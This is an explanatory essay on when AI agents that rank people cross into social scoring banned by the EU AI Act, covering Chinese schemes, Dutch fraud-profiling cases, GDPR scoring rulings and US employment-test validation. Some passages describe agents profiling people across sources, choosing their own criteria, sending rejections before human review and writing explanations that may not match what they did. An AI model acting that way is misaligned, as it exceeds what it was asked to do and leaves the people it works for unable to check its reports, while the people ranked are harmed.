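# Ranking people with AI agents: where legitimate evaluation ends and prohibited social scoring begins

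## What is the difference between ranking people and social scoring?

Ranking people means putting them in order by some measure. It is a routine part of hiring, lending, letting flats and treating patients, and much of the work now goes to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files and email. European law forbids one way of scoring people, "social scoring", and some AI developers forbid it too in their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with their models. Someone therefore has to work out where ordinary ranking stops and the forbidden kind begins. Four requests to an agent give an idea of the range:

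- An employer asks it to rank 40 CVs against a job description.
- A landlord asks it to score prospective tenants from their social media accounts.
- A manager asks it to rate staff for "loyalty" from their chat messages.
- A hospital asks it to put the patients in a waiting room in order of medical urgency.

Each request involves ranking people. The hospital's list probably has the highest stakes, since a mistake can kill someone, yet hardly anybody objects to triage itself. A hospital that declined to rank its patients would treat them in order of arrival, and some would die waiting. An employer with one vacancy and 40 applicants also has to prefer somebody, and without a written ranking, a recruiter still forms a preference mentally. So if the landlord's or the manager's request is wrong, ranking people can't be the only reason.

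The dispute is about purpose, data and consequences. The job description makes the purpose of the CV ranking clear, whereas "loyalty" could mean many things, including staying in the job or never complaining about it. As for data, applicants write CVs for employers to read, and a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure to treat the patient, but the tenants posted their holiday photos for friends. The consequences also differ. A low place in the triage order means a longer wait for someone who can safely wait, while a person with a low loyalty rating might be denied a promotion and never learn why.

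Small changes can turn social scoring into legitimate evaluation, or the reverse, so an agent can infer very little from the verb "rank" alone. The landlord's request could become legitimate if he asked for references from previous landlords instead of social media posts. The hospital's ranking could become social scoring if it passed its urgency scores to an employer.

### The terms

A score is any number, rank or label that an evaluation attaches to a person, so "612", "27th of 40" and "high risk" are all scores. This broad definition matches the European Commission's guidelines, which count numerical values, rankings and labels as scores, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

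A ranking places people relative to one another, so a person's rank can fall only because stronger candidates applied. Classification sorts people into groups. The Commission treats it as broader than "evaluation" because, unlike evaluation, it need not involve judging who is better. In practice, ranking and classification overlap, because an agent that sorts applicants into groups A, B and C has also ranked them coarsely.

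A selection procedure is any test, interview, requirement or ranking that an employer uses to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. The CV ranking is one, and the loyalty rating becomes one as soon as the manager consults it about a promotion, whatever the manager calls it.

Social scoring means evaluating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics in a way that leads to bad treatment, either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. Evaluation alone isn't enough, because then every reference letter would count as social scoring. A setting is unrelated if it has no apparent connection to the one in which the data arose. A bank that looks at how someone repaid earlier loans before granting a new one stays within a single setting, and FPF notes that ordinary credit scoring of this sort, on relevant financial data, falls outside the European ban.

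### China's social credit schemes

Social scoring owes its notoriety to China, but China has no single score for every citizen that decides how they may live. Many people elsewhere imagine one, calculated by an algorithm from camera and internet surveillance. Brussee's *China's social credit score*, an analysis for the think tank MERICS, traces the social credit system to the early 2000s and to ordinary credit scoring abroad, namely FICO in the United States and Schufa in Germany. In 2014 China's State Council, in its *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)*, called for credit records covering all of society, with rewards for keeping trust and punishments for breaking it. Jeremy Daum pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019) that the plan mentions no social credit score, though Brussee found a State Council reference from late 2016 to "exploring"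 a personal score system. Nationally, China has financial credit reporting, moral education and a set of blacklists. Since 2013 the Supreme People's Court has published the names of people who refuse to comply with court rulings, and it has airlines and railways refuse them air and high-speed rail tickets. Cao (2026) reports in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that the number of people on that list fell in 2024 and again in 2025. Blacklists come closest to the popular picture because the penalties can reach into unrelated fields. In Daum's example, a blacklisting for selling tainted food can count against an application to run a securities business. Still, a blacklisting follows a particular violation, not a running total of someone's conduct.

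Some Chinese cities did keep running totals. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions to the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering or jaywalking. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, 19 of about 330 Chinese cities have local schemes that combine rewards and punishments. It summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a city of one million that they anonymise as "Meritown". Every adult there starts with 1,000 points, and 389 rules add or subtract points. The total puts each person in one of eight levels, from AAA, which brings perks such as discounts on heating bills, down to D, which brings police monitoring. Because all points count towards the same total, 300 hours of volunteer work (+50) can cancel out abusing a family member (−50). Only 66% of the offences in Meritown's 2019 rules were breaches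 of legal obligations, although Daum thought that local deductions only followed such breaches. Most of the political offences concerned petitioning the local government, which is legal. In 2019 the central authorities stated that scores could not be used to penalise citizens, and Brussee likens the surviving schemes to airline loyalty programmes. The schemes can't all have been scaled back at once, since Meritown added a deduction for not wearing a mask during the pandemic. The current national policy, the *Opinions of the General Office of the CPC Central Committee* (2025), allows local governments to evaluate individuals as a reference for rewards but bars them from using "non-credit information" or private information, and it requires a basis in law or regulation for any penalty that reduces someone's rights. A national social credit law was still pending in January 2026, according to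 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* page.

### What changes when an agent does the scoring

Meritown's scheme needed a municipal office, data from the traffic police and the banks, and village and neighbourhood staff who reported on matters such as rubbish disposal. A landlord with an agent needs none of this, because the agent can collect the data itself, combine sources, keep records over time and act on the result.

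In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an agent can collect about a person. They built an agent, IcebergExplorer, and gave it only the full names and main affiliations of 30 computer scientists, who had consented. The agent writes search queries, scores the returned snippets for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens the promising pages. It then checks that each page is about the right person and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a profile. It uses gaps in the profile to choose the next round of queries.

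| Who did the profiling | Facts per person | Share of facts correct | Time per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues report that a profile costs less than $3, so an employer could profile 40 applicants for less than $120. They list headhunting firms that screen candidates at scale among the parties with a motive to build such profiles.

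The researchers picked 30 academics as subjects because academics leave plenty of well-organised public data, so these results are close to the upper limit. An agent would probably find less about a plumber looking for a flat. I think the errors matter more than they appear to from the averages. At 93% accuracy, a file of 96 facts contains about seven false ones. One of them could move a tenant down the list, and a landlord who sees only the final ranking has no way of noticing the error.

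Combining sources produces information that no single source contains. In an example from the same study, someone posts a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email with the name masked and mentions that it is their first paper. In another post, they praise the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. If the city has only one university, an agent can search the conference's public list of accepted papers and recover the name. Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to, for much the same reason. Based on its experiments, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) advises platforms to assume that others can link pseudonymous users to their real identities at scale.

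Chen and colleagues describe the harm as "context collapse", in which people publish something for a limited purpose and a stranger uses it in a way they never foresaw. They asked 60 people to rate how invasive different uses would be. Respondents rated a profile an agent had assembled across sources as worse than a fact a model had inferred from one document. But they disagreed about whether looking into public information invades privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". So the landlord's likely defence, that the tenants had made everything public themselves, would persuade only some people.

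Keeping records is a smaller technical step, but it can turn a single look into something more like Meritown's running total. A recruiter who once glanced at an applicant's posts will have forgotten most of them a year later, but an agent with access to files can keep the profile and add to it every month.

An AI agent can also act on its ranking. Older scoring software typically gives a number to a person, who decides what to do about it. An agent with an email account can rank 40 applicants and send 39 rejections, possibly before anyone has reviewed the criteria. It may also have chosen those criteria itself. If a landlord types "find me reliable tenants", the agent decides what counts as evidence of reliability, which could include social media activity the landlord never mentioned.

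### Two bodies of rules

Two bodies of law are relevant to these requests, and they address different concerns. American selection law is based on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination, and on the federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which explain how employers should check their selection procedures. Its central questions are whether a criterion fits the job and whom it excludes. The source of the employer's data is not an issue in itself.

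Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act bans social scoring, and a central question under it is whether the consequences of a score are related to the context the data came from. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers landlords and public offices as well as employers, whereas Title VII covers only employment.

A criterion can raise one of these concerns without the other. For example, an employer might use information from someone's dating profile that predicts job performance well. A criterion taken from the CV, which the applicant wrote for the employer to read, might still exclude far more women than men for no job-related reason.

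Neither set of rules was written for agents. The 1978 guidelines were written for tests, interviews and formal requirements, which an employer picks in advance and can study before relying on them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before general-purpose agents were in common use, and its ban refers to AI systems "for the evaluation or classification" of people. That wording fits a product designed to score people, but a general-purpose agent may book flights and then rank tenants on the same day because someone asked it to.

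## What does the European ban on social scoring prohibit?

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans AI systems that score people, but only when several conditions hold at the same time:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people, singly or in groups, over a certain period of time.
3. It does so on the basis of their social behaviour, or of personal or personality characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
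4. The score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment that is either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The ban applies only to a practice that meets all four conditions. Either of the two kinds of bad treatment in the fourth condition is enough to meet it. An agent that ranks people will usually meet the first three, so most of the argument will be about the fourth.

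The fullest explanation of this wording is in the guidelines the Commission issued in February 2025. They are not binding; according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its overview *Prohibited practices* on them.

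### Which systems and evaluations count

A general-purpose agent can fall under the ban even if nobody built it to score people. The Commission takes the ban to cover systems "intended or used" for evaluating people, so a landlord who asks an ordinary agent to score tenants meets this condition. The agent's developer and the landlord are each responsible for their own part, the developer as provider (whoever develops a system and places it on the market) and the landlord as deployer (whoever uses it in their work). Evans and Nance, two lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, point out that Article 5 uses neither of these defined terms, and conclude that it also covers others, such as a company that puts a prohibited system on the market under somebody else's brand.

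The ban applies to evaluation "over a certain period of time", but scoring a person only once doesn't necessarily avoid it, because the Commission looks at the period that the data covers. A one-time rating that uses data from one very specific context falls outside the ban. As an example that meets the condition, the Commission describes a migration authority that monitors a refugee camp with cameras and motion sensors and uses the accumulated data to assess who might abscond. On this reading, a landlord who scores an applicant once, from five years of social media posts, probably meets the condition. An employer who scores CVs can't count on falling outside it either, since a CV covers a whole working life. Triage based on one set of readings is much closer to a one-time rating.

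User ratings are mostly outside the ban. When passengers give a driver stars, the platform only adds up human judgements, which may not require AI. The ban may apply if an AI system combines the stars with other information to evaluate the driver. An agent asked whether a driver is reliable could easily do this by reading the reviews and the driver's social media accounts, then producing one label from both.

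In principle, the ban also does not cover scores for companies. The Commission makes an exception for a score that aggregates the scores of a company's employees, or of a school's students, and directly affects them.

The categories of data are very broad. Social behaviour includes volunteering, attending cultural events, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, health, family situation, type of car, reliability and performance at work. Every hiring or promotion decision probably uses at least one of these.

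The Act also covers known, inferred and predicted characteristics alike, so a landlord can't defend a score by saying that the agent only made a guess. Known characteristics are inputs that someone can usually verify, such as the salary on a tenant's payslip. Inferred characteristics are derived from other information, such as a salary guessed from holiday photos. Predicted characteristics are estimates from patterns, such as the chance that the tenant will pay late. The Commission says that these differences may matter for accuracy and fairness, particularly where the processing is opaque.

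### When a score leads to bad treatment

The score has to be a cause of the treatment, but the harm needn't have happened yet. The Commission considers it enough that a system is capable of producing such treatment, or that someone intends it to. Otherwise the Act could hardly ban selling a scoring system before its first use.

The ban can apply even if the score is only one cause of a decision. For example, it can cover a public authority that combines an AI score for trustworthiness with an official's own assessment, provided that the score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision. An employer therefore can't escape the ban just by having a manager sign off on the agent's ranking. Such sign-offs may also be unreliable. When the Dutch data protection authority consulted on the ban, respondents cited research in which people relied too heavily on social scores even when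 the system was transparent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks feedback on AI social scoring prohibition*. The respondents wanted independent audits and a way for people to challenge their scores.

An organisation also can't avoid the ban by buying a score from someone else. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that obtains a creditworthiness score from a specialist company, which calculated it using information about people's behaviour from a variety of sources. The authority's treatment of people still results from the score, even though another organisation produced it.

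"Unfavourable" treatment only means being treated worse than other people, while "detrimental" treatment requires actual harm. Selecting someone for an extra fraud inspection is unfavourable whether or not the inspector finds anything. Rewards can also be unfavourable to those who don't get them, because giving some people priority for housing pushes others back in the queue. By that logic, every ranking for a single job or flat treats somebody unfavourably, and the remaining question is whether the context is unrelated or the treatment disproportionate.

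### Unrelated data

The test of "no apparent connection" comes from the Commission, which compares the data with the purpose of the evaluation. It also treats a context as unrelated where using the data leads to generalised surveillance. In most such cases, it adds, the people concerned could not reasonably have expected the use. Its examples show the line better than the test does:

| Purpose of the score | Data on the permitted side | Data on the prohibited side |
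| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding benefit fraud | Lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit | A spouse's nationality or ethnic origin, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work |
| Pricing insurance | Speeding and unsafe driving, recorded by a device in the car | Spending data from a bank, unrelated to eligibility for life insurance |
| Granting credit | Income, expenses and other financial circumstances | Unrelated personal characteristics |
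| Selecting tax returns for inspection | Yearly income, property, cars | Social habits, internet connections |
| Deciding who gets help finding work | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |

The agencies in the last two rows combine relevant and unrelated data in one score. The Commission still treats these scores as prohibited, so including relevant data doesn't make the unrelated data acceptable. The Commission's example about help for jobseekers resembles a real Polish system for profiling the unemployed, which Poland abandoned as unconstitutional.

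Data can come from many sources and still be related to the purpose of an evaluation. For example, a hospital may gather health data from various places to diagnose a patient. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the data is necessary for the diagnosis and its use doesn't normally harm patients. An online shop may likewise evaluate its customers for payment fraud, using their past transactions and other objectively relevant factors.

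### Disproportionate treatment

The other alternative concerns how severe the consequences of the score are compared with the behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, a municipality scores residents for trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores. Residents lose points for not volunteering enough, returning library books late, leaving rubbish out on the wrong day or paying local taxes late. Apart from its use of AI, this scheme closely resembles the points schemes of some Chinese cities.

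In a harsher example, a public agency scores families to find children at risk, and removes children for reasons that include missed doctors' appointments and traffic fines. The agency might well have reason to collect some of this information, such as the missed appointments, but a traffic fine does not justify removing a child.

The permitted examples also depend on proportionality. A car insurer may raise a speeding driver's premium, but only in line with the added risk. An online shop may offer faster returns to customers who buy a lot and send little back, since everyone else can still use the standard returns process. Refusing all returns from low-scoring customers would be harder to justify.

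### The Dutch cases

Several of these examples resemble things that Dutch authorities did. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration profiled parents for fraud and labelled many of them as cases of "deliberate intent/gross negligence". The Commission's account lists low income and dual nationality among the criteria. If a parent had a high risk score, an official inspected their file. The administration then often stopped the benefit, demanded repayment and denied the parent the standard instalment plan. Many families fell heavily into debt. As early as 2017, the Dutch national ombudsman had described the treatment of 232 such families as disproportionately harsh.

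The case meets both alternative conditions for the ban. Dual nationality has no apparent bearing on whether a parent claimed too much for childcare, and demanding back the whole benefit is a severe response to a mistake on a form. Many of the cases the authorities pursued seem to have involved such mistakes. According to PPC Land, a 2024 Dutch research report found that policymakers treated benefit fraud as deliberate, although most cases involved errors or minor violations.

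SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate Dutch system, linked data held by different public bodies, including data on work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts, and flagged people for fraud investigation. The government kept the risk model secret. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight benefit fraud.

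The tax administration also kept a register of fraud signals, the Fraude Signaleringsvoorziening (FSV), which drew on the administration's own systems, other authorities and third parties. FPF reports that the Dutch data protection authority found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and its purpose was too vaguely defined. People in the register are still in dispute with the state. The Council of State held that one of them could challenge in court a finance ministry letter refusing compensation.

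None of these rulings concerned the AI Act, which did not yet apply to the conduct. They are better evidence of the harm legislators wanted to prevent than of how a court would read Article 5(1)(c). They also show that older law could already be applied to the worst cases, although in the childcare scandal that happened too late for many families.

### Employee evaluations and the burden of proof

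Recital 31, the passage in the Act's preamble that explains the ban, exempts lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose. The Commission lists some that are not prohibited in themselves, including credit scoring, fraud prevention and "specific employee evaluations". It gives no worked example of an employee evaluation, so employers have to guess how specific one must be. A yearly review against the duties in a job description is presumably specific enough.

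The manager who wants staff rated for "loyalty" from their chat messages is in a more doubtful position. The messages come from work and the rating would affect staff at work, so the manager can argue that the context is the same. That argument fails if the agent also reads private messages. Even if it reads only work messages, the treatment could be unjustified, for instance if someone loses a promotion for complaining about the canteen. Rating "loyalty" is also unlikely to count as a specific purpose, because the term is so vague.

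If a regulator investigates, the provider and the deployer have to show that the practice is legitimate. The Commission expects them to explain how the system works and what data it uses, and to demonstrate that:

- the data relates to the context in which they use the score;
- they collected it lawfully;
- the system performs as intended;
- any bad treatment is justified and proportionate.

This list is demanding for someone who typed one sentence to an agent. The landlord who asked for "reliable tenants" would have to know which pages the agent opened and how much weight it gave to each. He probably doesn't know this unless the agent kept a log.

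### What data protection law adds

A practice that falls outside the ban must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is often stricter. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with them. FPF sees a clear link between this principle and the ban on using data from unrelated contexts. But an organisation can breach the GDPR principle earlier, simply by putting data to a new use that the person could not have foreseen. The breach doesn't require a score, evaluation over a period of time or any bad treatment.

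The Court of Justice has dealt with scores under the GDPR in two important judgments. The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The score is the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments. SCHUFA calculates it by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

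The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is profiling, and is also an automated decision in its own right if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the lender that it didn't know how the score worked. In its guidelines, the Commission relies on the judgment and treats scoring like SCHUFA's as a possible "evaluation" under the AI Act.

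In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at the assessment. The court held that people have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, including the procedures and principles behind the score, as FPF explains. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer has to be able to understand the explanation.

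Both judgments could matter for agents. If an employer sends rejections straight from an agent's ranking, the ranking closely resembles an automated decision. A rejected applicant could then ask how the agent produced it. An agent that chose its own criteria during the task may not have followed a stable procedure that can be described, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not match what it did.

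### AI for hiring, and emotions at work

The AI Act does not ban ranking job applicants. Its Annex III lists AI systems for recruiting and selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, as "high-risk". It also lists systems that inform decisions on promotion or dismissal, monitor workers' performance, or score individuals' credit. High-risk systems are legal if they meet conditions that include risk management, good data governance, transparency and human oversight.

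According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a high-risk system is prohibited whenever its use meets all the conditions of a ban. A recruiter could use a lawful CV-ranking product and then break the ban by adding applicants' dating profiles to its inputs. The Commission thinks that complying with the high-risk duties may help keep a system from falling under the ban, since a provider that documents its data sources is likely to notice an unrelated source.

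Those duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for hiring systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, employers who use a ranking tool are subject to the Act's ban but not to its detailed rules on data and oversight. Data protection and discrimination law apply to them throughout.

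Article 5(1)(f) separately bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if no one is scored and no data is used in an unrelated context. It exists partly because the technology is unreliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and partly because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse. A call centre breaks this ban if it uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not cover detecting physical states such as fatigue.

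It's less clear whether the ban on inferring emotions covers text. The Bundesnetzagentur limits it to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, and so does Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Denmark's digital agency, in *Forbudt brug af AI*. On that view, the ban doesn't cover an agent that infers emotions from chat messages. But Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, cited the ban in its *Provvedimento del 14 maggio 2026* (2026), when it warned Myndoor, a startup whose plug-in estimates employees' stress from what they write in Slack and Teams.

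Employees choose whether to switch the plug-in on, and employers don't see individual results. But an employer could request a weekly report on its workforce's stress level if at least ten people were using the plug-in. Only one company had received such a report, and the Garante had no evidence that the company could identify anybody. The Garante therefore issued a warning about future reports and imposed no fine. The formal warning cites articles of the GDPR and the Italian data protection code, according to PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* (2026). In its reasoning, the Garante used the AI Act to support the view that employers should not receive such inferences at all.

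So the Italian warning is weak evidence that text counts under Article 5(1)(f). The Italian employment rules are the bigger obstacle for the manager with the loyalty rating. They forbid employers to collect information irrelevant to the job, which the Garante says includes employees' emotional lives.

### Are "unrelated" and "disproportionate" too vague?

The Act defines neither word. When the Commission consulted the public before writing its guidelines, respondents strongly agreed that people needed a clearer line between legitimate and prohibited uses, according to CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025). Industry organisations, providers and deployers made up 47% of the respondents and ordinary citizens about 6%, so this was largely a complaint from those the Act regulates. But some campaigners want clarity too. CAIDP Europe, a civil society group, urged the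 Dutch authority to keep the ban unambiguous and free of loopholes.

The guidelines only partly answer the complaint. "No apparent connection" is hardly more precise than "unrelated", and the Commission uses it in two senses. Sometimes it means that the data came from another part of life, as with bank records in life insurance, and sometimes that the data is irrelevant, wherever it came from. For example, a benefits office may have learned the nationality of a claimant's spouse from the claim form, so the data came from the same context in which the office uses it. Most people would want the ban to cover that case, but the wording about contexts doesn't obviously do so, and a lawyer might have to rely on "unjustified" treatment instead.

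Some of the Commission's examples are also hard to reconcile. It allows authorities to use data on refugees' behaviour in a camp to decide on their resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. Yet it treats performance at work as unrelated to benefit fraud. If obeying camp rules is relevant to getting a job, a landlord could argue that party photos are relevant to being a quiet neighbour. The guidelines don't settle the separate question of whether predictive value is enough to make such data fair to use.

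The best defence of the vague wording is that a precise list would be easy to evade. If legislators banned a list of data types, a company could rename its variables or infer the same facts from other data. Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, which courts have long applied without a definition for each new setting. Other laws often supply the detail. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and FPF notes that the directive also bars them from obtaining data from social networks.

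This defence works well for lenders, who can look up which data they may use, but less well for a landlord or small employer in a country where no law lists the relevant data. They have only the two adjectives and the Commission's examples to guide them, and none of the examples involves a private landlord choosing a tenant.

### Enforcement

Courts and regulators would normally settle such questions case by case, but they have hardly begun. The rules on enforcing the ban took effect on 2 August 2025, six months after the ban itself. FPF knew of no enforcement action on social scoring when it wrote its commentary, and there seems to have been none since, as of early December 2026.

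In September 2026, the Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The agency enforces the social scoring ban in Denmark, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, while the Danish data protection authority handles predictive policing and biometric categorisation.

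A company that breaches any Article 5 ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These are maximums, as Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses, and the actual amount depends on the case. Large providers have good reason to take these fines seriously. A landlord who uses an agent to score a dozen applicants without telling them runs a much smaller risk, mainly because they are unlikely to find out.

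## How can anyone show that a ranking measures fitness for the job?

An employer needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better, or that the scored task is a fair sample of the job. Gathering this evidence is called validation. Since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, American law has required it of employers whose selection criteria exclude one group much more than another.

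### Griggs v. Duke Power

Duke Power ran a generating station in North Carolina with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the company had required a high school education for jobs outside Labor since 1955. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees in those jobs to pass two aptitude tests as well. Soon afterward, the company let current employees without a diploma transfer out of Labor if they passed the Wonderlic general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test.

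These requirements excluded far more Black people than white people. In North Carolina, 34% of white men but 12% of Black men had finished high school. The pass marks on the tests were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

The Court found no evidence that either requirement was related to the work. The company had not studied the question, and a vice president testified only that it expected the requirements to improve the workforce in general. The company's own experience suggested otherwise. White employees hired before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs satisfactorily, and those without diplomas were promoted roughly in proportion to their numbers.

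In Griggs v. Duke Power, the US Supreme Court held that the employer must show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship to the employment in question". Employers may use tests, but a test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". An agent that is given 40 CVs and told only to "find the best people" has no job to measure them for. It will probably reward degrees and well-known employers, much as Duke Power rewarded diplomas.

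### Albemarle Paper v. Moody

After *Griggs*, employers that used tests had a reason to commission studies of them. Albemarle Paper, which ran a mill in the same state, required applicants for skilled work to pass the Wonderlic and the Beta, a nonverbal intelligence test. It commissioned a study four months before its own trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court criticized that study in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

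An industrial psychologist spent half a day at the mill and designed the study, which plant officials then carried out without his supervision. They gave the tests to 105 employees in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors, who didn't know the test scores, ranked the employees in each group. The Beta scores had a statistically significant correlation with the rankings in three groups. At least one of the Wonderlic's two interchangeable versions did in seven. The trial court accepted this as proof that the tests were job-related, but the Supreme Court found four defects:

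- The results were an "odd patchwork". A test might work for one group of jobs and not for the next, and the company had not analysed the skills each job needed, so it had no grounds for applying a result to other jobs.
- The supervisors had to decide who "did a better job" without any stated criteria, even when comparing people in different jobs.
- The study mostly covered jobs near the top of each career ladder, but the company used the tests to select beginners.
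- The employees in the study were experienced and all but four were white, whereas the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white.

The psychologist counted a correlation as significant if it would arise by chance no more than five times in 100. Ten groups and three test forms gave 30 correlations, so one or two would probably have passed even if the tests measured nothing. The Court didn't make this argument, but it applies to any company that tries an AI tool on many jobs and advertises the ones where it worked.

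### How validation works

The main American standard for validation is the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. The guidelines require employers to do a validity study only if a procedure has an adverse impact. The four-fifths rule is the usual first check for adverse impact. The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines, but the validation methods come from psychology and would still be used without them.

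Suppose an employer wants to hire payroll clerks. It first does a job analysis to establish what clerks do and which parts of the work matter most, perhaps by watching clerks at work and interviewing their supervisors. The analysis may show that clerks enter hours, calculate deductions and answer questions from staff, and that finding errors before payday matters most.

For some kinds of study, the employer also has to choose a measure of performance, such as the number of errors a clerk misses in a year. The technical standards in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) accept measures such as output, lateness and length of service if the employer can show that they matter in the job. Supervisors' ratings are acceptable too, but supervisors need careful instructions, and the selection scores must not influence their ratings. A supervisor who knows that the agent ranked a clerk first may rate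 that clerk generously, which would make the agent look like a good predictor.

The employer then gathers one or more of three kinds of evidence.

Criterion-related evidence is a statistical link between scores and performance. In a predictive study, the employer could test everyone who applies over a year, hire without looking at the scores, and later compare the scores with the errors each clerk missed. A concurrent study is faster because it tests clerks who already work there, as Albemarle did.

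Content evidence shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the work. The employer could give applicants a payroll file containing ten mistakes and count how many they find. The more closely the task and its setting resemble the job, the stronger this evidence is. A typing test would be much weaker evidence, even though clerks type all day, because typing skill doesn't separate good clerks from bad ones.

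Construct evidence concerns an underlying trait, such as conscientiousness. The employer has to define the trait, show that the procedure measures it rather than something similar, and show that the trait matters for important parts of the job. This takes a series of studies, and the guidelines describe it as an "extensive and arduous effort".

Under the guidelines, content evidence alone can't support a procedure that claims to measure traits such as intelligence, personality, judgement or leadership. So if an agent reads CVs and scores each applicant for "leadership potential", the employer needs statistical evidence, however sensible the agent's reasons sound. The same would apply to a manager's "loyalty" rating.

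Content evidence can support scoring the experience listed on a CV if the specific tasks in the earlier work resemble those in the new job. Three years of reconciling wage records would count for an applicant to a payroll clerk job, even if their earlier title was "office assistant". An agent that compares tasks could find this experience, which matching job titles would miss.

### How much a correlation is worth

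A criterion-related study usually produces a validity coefficient, r, the correlation between scores and performance. If r is 0, higher scores don't go with better performance, and if r is 1, the scores predict it perfectly. For most selection procedures, r is between 0.1 and 0.5.

These numbers are easier to interpret as hiring results. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and are linearly related with correlation r, the share of people in the top half of the ranking who turn out to be in the top half of performers is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That share is about 60% when r = 0.3 and 67% when r = 0.5, compared with 50% for picking people at random.

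If a ranking correlates with job performance at r = 0.3, an employer that hires 100 people from the top half gets about 60 above-average performers, instead of the 50 it would expect from hiring at random. A large employer would welcome that gain, but about 40 of the people it hires will still be below average. About 40 of every 100 people in the bottom half would have been above average.

Comparing individuals is much less reliable, especially when they are close together in the ranking. This table shows the approximate chance that the higher-ranked of two applicants would be the better performer, in a ranking of 40:

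| Applicants compared | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st and 40th | 83% | 96% |
| 1st and 10th | 63% | 72% |
| 1st and 2nd | 54% | 57% |
| 20th and 21st | just over 50% | 51% |

The 20th and 21st applicants typically differ by about 0.06 standard deviations in score. If scores correlate with performance at r = 0.3, their expected difference in performance is 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The part of the difference that the scores can't predict has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)), or about 1.35, so the scores are almost no help in predicting which of the two will perform better.

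A list of applicants that an agent has numbered from 1 to 40 implies far more precision than the evidence can support. A recruiter with time for five interviews can reasonably stop after the fifth name, but it would be hard to defend telling the sixth applicant that the first five were better suited to the job.

### Why studies misjudge r

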